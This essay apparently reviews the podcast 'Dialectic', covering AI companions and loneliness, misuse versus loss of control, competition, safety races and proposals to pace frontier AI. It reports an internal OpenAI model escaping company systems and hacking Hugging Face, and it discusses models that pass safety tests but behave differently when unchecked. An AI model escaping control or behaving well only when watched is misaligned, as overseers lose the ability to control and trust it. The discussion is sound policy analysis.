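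The philosopher Valerie Tiberius gives a reason to doubt that such a program could be a friend. In the Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News*, she defines ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship between people who care about each other for their own sake. Einhorn Collaborative's *Insisting on What AI Still Can’t Replace*, an opinion piece from a foundation that works on social connection, objects that a model has no needs for anyone to meet. Both objections count against a program that takes a friend's place, but they matter less for one that introduces two neighbours and then leaves them alone, since a good host can introduce people without being close to either of them.

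It is harder for Scherer to show that people end up with more company. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a randomised study by MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly gave each of them text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with text, voice seemed to help with loneliness at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

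That pattern is a warning for Eigen, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and it tested a general assistant instead of a product designed to introduce people to each other.

The companion service Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, which raise a more serious concern than loneliness. The lawsuits are allegations about particular users, so they don't establish how companions affect a typical user. But a study of average loneliness could miss a rare, severe harm.

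Privacy matters more for a mutual friend than for most chatbots, because the friend would store what two people had each told it in confidence, possibly about each other. Eigen's users would need to know what happens to those conversations if the company fails.

A trial of Eigen's product should not rely on user satisfaction. Nguyen gives his students an example that shows why. If most people earn $20,000 a year and want $60,000, a government can satisfy them by raising their incomes or by persuading them to want less. An AI friend could likewise make people content by reducing their wish for human company. Time spent in the app is no better a measure, because Scherer himself complains about products that maximise it. Even counting introductions would invite value capture, since the program could arrange hundreds of meetings that nobody wanted.

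A convincing trial would randomly assign groups of acquaintances to Eigen's product, an ordinary chatbot or nothing new, and follow them for at least six months. It would have to assign whole groups because a product that works will also affect its users' friends. Researchers would measure loneliness and time spent with other people, compare what users and their friends report, and ask both what the new relationships were like. Then they would switch the product off. If Scherer is right, the people who had used it would still be seeing more of each other several months later.

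## Risk, concentrated power and whether progress should be limited

*Dialectic*'s guests have spent more time on loneliness and weakened judgement, which mainly affect people who choose to use an AI product, than on harms that could also reach people who never use one. For example, a criminal could plan an attack with a model's help, or a developer could lose control of what it has built. Most guests who have touched on these harms are progress-minded, meaning they think new technology and economic growth do more good than harm and should go faster.

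### Progress and its costs

Maxwell Meyer, a guest in September 2025, makes the most general case. He founded and edits *Arena*, a magazine about technology, capitalism and what Dahl calls "civilizational progress", and works with the investor Joe Lonsdale at the venture firm 8VC. In his newsletter, Dahl sums up their conversation as "Technology, progress, capitalism, and loving the USA from rockets to country roads".

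Capitalism has worked well where several firms compete, customers can judge what they buy, and firms bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, only partly meets those conditions. Few companies can afford the training runs, and an accident could hurt people who aren't customers. Someone could share Meyer's enthusiasm for rockets and markets and still want different rules for frontier AI.

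In April 2025, D.A. Wallach, the musician and biotech investor, responded to calls for limits by arguing that people should focus on present problems. That makes sense in medicine, where a debate about 2040 doesn't help a patient who needs a drug this year. But it assumes that people can wait for a danger to arrive before they prepare for it, which is risky if AI improves as fast as Wang expects.

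A month later Anjan Katta, whose company Daylight makes a tablet with a paper-like screen, accused the technology industry of optimising its means while being confused about its goals. Companies keep improving means such as faster models, in his view, without knowing what they want them for. This complaint isn't a call to slow down. Anyone following Wallach's advice has to answer it, because they need to know their goals before they can tell which present problems deserve attention.

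The journalist Jasmine Sun was more interested in who loses out. In *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, Dahl says she keeps returning to a line from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, that the short run can be a lifetime. Even if AI eventually makes everyone richer, the adjustment could last for some people's whole careers. She would tax the windfall, hire ten times as many teachers and pay them double. That would make the teaching wage bill about twenty times larger, so the plan needs both an enormous windfall and a government willing to tax it.

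Sun also told Dahl that people in Silicon Valley talk only to each other. Companies there aim their messages at recruits, investors and business customers, and those messages sound alien to people who don't want to live forever or stop working.

### Where the slant comes from

Dahl raises difficult subjects. One 20-minute chapter of Wang's episode covers "Competition vs. Power Concentration, and Whether Progress Is Inevitable", along with the myths that AI needs. The next two chapters, on meaning, work and how to live after AGI, take up more than half an hour. With Scherer, Dahl spent 29 minutes on questions a sceptic would also have asked, about why anyone needs an AI friend and how people could trust one.

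Dahl's framing is friendlier to the industry. He and Wang discussed "what it will take for the rest of us to see what he sees", which treats the listener's disbelief as what needs explaining. Dahl also describes the AI industry's "narrative and political challenges". Wang told him that researchers who look down on public storytelling shouldn't be surprised when society adopts stories they dislike, which Dahl labels "doomer" stories. A bad story can put people off a good technology, but people may also dislike the story because they have understood it.

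The slant therefore comes from both the guests and the questions, though more from the guests. Dahl asks what AI will do to friendship, craft and meaning, and lets guests talk about their worries on all three. The question of whether developers should be building AI this fast rarely appears in his chapter titles and notes. Few of his guests would raise it unprompted, since most of them start, fund or work for technology companies.

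Booking different guests would change this more than asking different questions. Episodes 1 to 47, 49 and 53, which run to about July 2026, feature 50 people. None is an alignment researcher, someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and Dahl presents none as an AI policy specialist or an advocate of pausing AI development. Nabeel Qureshi, a former visiting scholar at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, comes closest to policy. Sun reports on AI, and Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* hosts an interview series about it.

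Wang's views on risk therefore went out without a specialist to answer them. He made four claims, which Dahl summarises:

1. People who misuse AI are a greater worry than machines that escape control.
2. The loss of individual liberty that could follow is a larger risk still.
3. Competition prevents serious concentrations of power.
4. People who dislike who is deciding should get involved.

### Misuse and loss of control

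Misuse is easier to picture than loss of control, since it takes only a capable model and a person who wants to do harm. The best reply on loss of control comes from people who build the models, in "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The blogger Zvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The employees who signed argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can say how much faster progress would then become. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in case society needs more time.

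Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, where Wang also works, wrote in a comment that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Wang's own theory of evals supports Dotiwalla and gives Wang reason to worry more about control than he does. According to Wang, AI falls short on whatever people struggle to state. That would include good behaviour that lasts when nobody is checking, so a model might pass every safety test in use and still lack it.

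About a week before the statement, an internal OpenAI model got out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wallach could reasonably have treated such an event as hypothetical in April 2025, but by his own standard it now deserves attention.

One incident doesn't establish that escape is a greater danger than misuse, and neither does the statement, because its wording is vague enough for people with very different fears to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, called it too soft. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would close immediately if its engineers disagreed like that. Zvi shares some of his frustration but thinks the signatures justified the vagueness. The statement is good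 evidence that many people inside the companies take loss of control seriously, but it does little to establish how likely that outcome is.

For some policies, the ranking makes little difference. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether or not a criminal is using it, so testing for that ability addresses both worries. Checking customers' identities helps only against misuse.

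### Individual liberty

Wang told Dahl that "maybe pluralism is just the most highly prized value to me", which explains why he puts liberty first. Recent events give him some support. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a standoff in which, according to the employees, the Pentagon wanted permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Governments that watched everyone used to need huge numbers of clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse or leak, but models could take over much of the reading and listening.

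One objection to Wang is that people have sometimes won back their liberty from a government, but nobody could recover from extinction. The objection is weaker if a government could use AI to watch its opponents closely enough to stay in power indefinitely. Both losses might then be permanent, and the comparison would depend on which is more likely, which neither Wang nor his critics can measure.

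The law can protect liberty directly. Amodei's proposals from June, as Ojha summarises them in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, include limits on domestic autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections, restrictions on data brokers and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. These measures don't depend on how many AI companies there are, but they do require legislatures to act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

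### Competition as a safeguard

To counter concentrated power, Wang says, "there just needs to be a lot of competition". Competition helps when people need only one company to agree to something, but it makes it harder to get every company to refuse.

Suppose that each of five companies has an 80% chance of refusing a certain request, and that each decides independently. If a citizen wants help with lawful but unpopular research, a single company would agree only 20% of the time, but at least one of the five would agree 67% of the time, so competition protects this person. If a government wants a surveillance tool, the same competition raises its chance of getting one from 20% to 67%.

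Something like the second case happened in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic refused the arrangement, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. Employees of these two competitors defended liberty by urging both companies, in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", to refuse together instead of deciding separately.

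Competition can also push developers to cut safety work. Imagine that two laboratories must each decide whether to spend three months on safety before they train a stronger model. The scores below are invented, and higher is better:

| | Laboratory B takes the time | Laboratory B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A takes the time | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
| Laboratory A skips it | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

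A scores one point more by skipping the work, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip it and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by doing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from this dilemma and reports a growing consensus that any laboratory slowing down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. A regulator could change the result by taking two points from any laboratory that skipped the work. Skipping would then score 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while doing the work would still score 3 and 1.

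Real companies have more reason to be careful than the table suggests, because they bear some of the damage from their own accidents. According to Zvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had at least partly halted to fix its alignment problems. Customers may also leave a company whose models misbehave. These pressures are weakest when the damage falls on outsiders, and loss of control is an extreme case.

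Wang's remedy also conflicts with his worry about misuse. The most thorough competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a July letter in their favour, whose supporters appeal to the open-source tradition of building on other people's work. Anthropic didn't sign it, and Amodei replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. An open-weight model weakens its developer's control of the market, but the developer can't take it back from a criminal who has downloaded it. If malicious people are the main danger, Wang needs to explain which kinds of competition he would accept.

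One answer would be for AI companies to compete on products while cooperating on the pace of development. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" while hoping for many superintelligent AIs instead of one, so a person can share much of Wang's pluralism and still want a way to slow development. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who also signed, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Rival companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product look much like a cartel, which is one reason to involve the government.

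Amodei set out a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Albanie's figures, task length has recently doubled every four months, so the wait would equal half to three-quarters of a doubling. Amodei opposes a general pause.

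David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, because assessments and evaluators cost a small laboratory a larger share of its budget. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. The waiting period would restrain Anthropic too, but if every leading laboratory had to wait, Anthropic would lose little ground to the others.

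Legislators could answer much of the objection by exempting small developers and having people outside the labs write the tests. Sacks's charge is a reason to watch who drafts the rules, but developers still have an incentive to skip safety work, and adding competitors wouldn't remove it.

### Getting involved

Wang tells people who resent big technology companies' power over AI to "just get involved". He thinks many people contradict themselves by calling AI a scam while begging it to stop disrupting their field. The two complaints are more compatible than he allows. An illustrator can think that image models do poor work and still lose commissions to them, because clients will accept poor work at a low enough price.

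The July statement is good evidence for his advice. Zvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and politicians would probably have paid less attention to the same words from outsiders. The statement also gives some idea of how hard it is for insiders to speak out. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries. Almost a quarter of these (267) were anonymous, even though the statement asked only for preparations. Signatories made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI operation, according to a rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts.

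Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave nearly the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). There is a good argument for leaving, because careful employees lend a company their skill and reputation, which help it compete. But those who stay can see problems that outsiders can't, and may be able to stop a bad decision. Which choice does more good probably depends on the job, since someone with the authority to delay a release has more reason to stay than someone whose warnings go unread.

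Most people will never have that choice, because no laboratory will hire them. They can vote, campaign or work in government, and some of this has had results. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety warned of a catastrophe if companies build highly capable systems before solving alignment. Even after passing those laws, they wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent it, and they called on the laboratories to work together.
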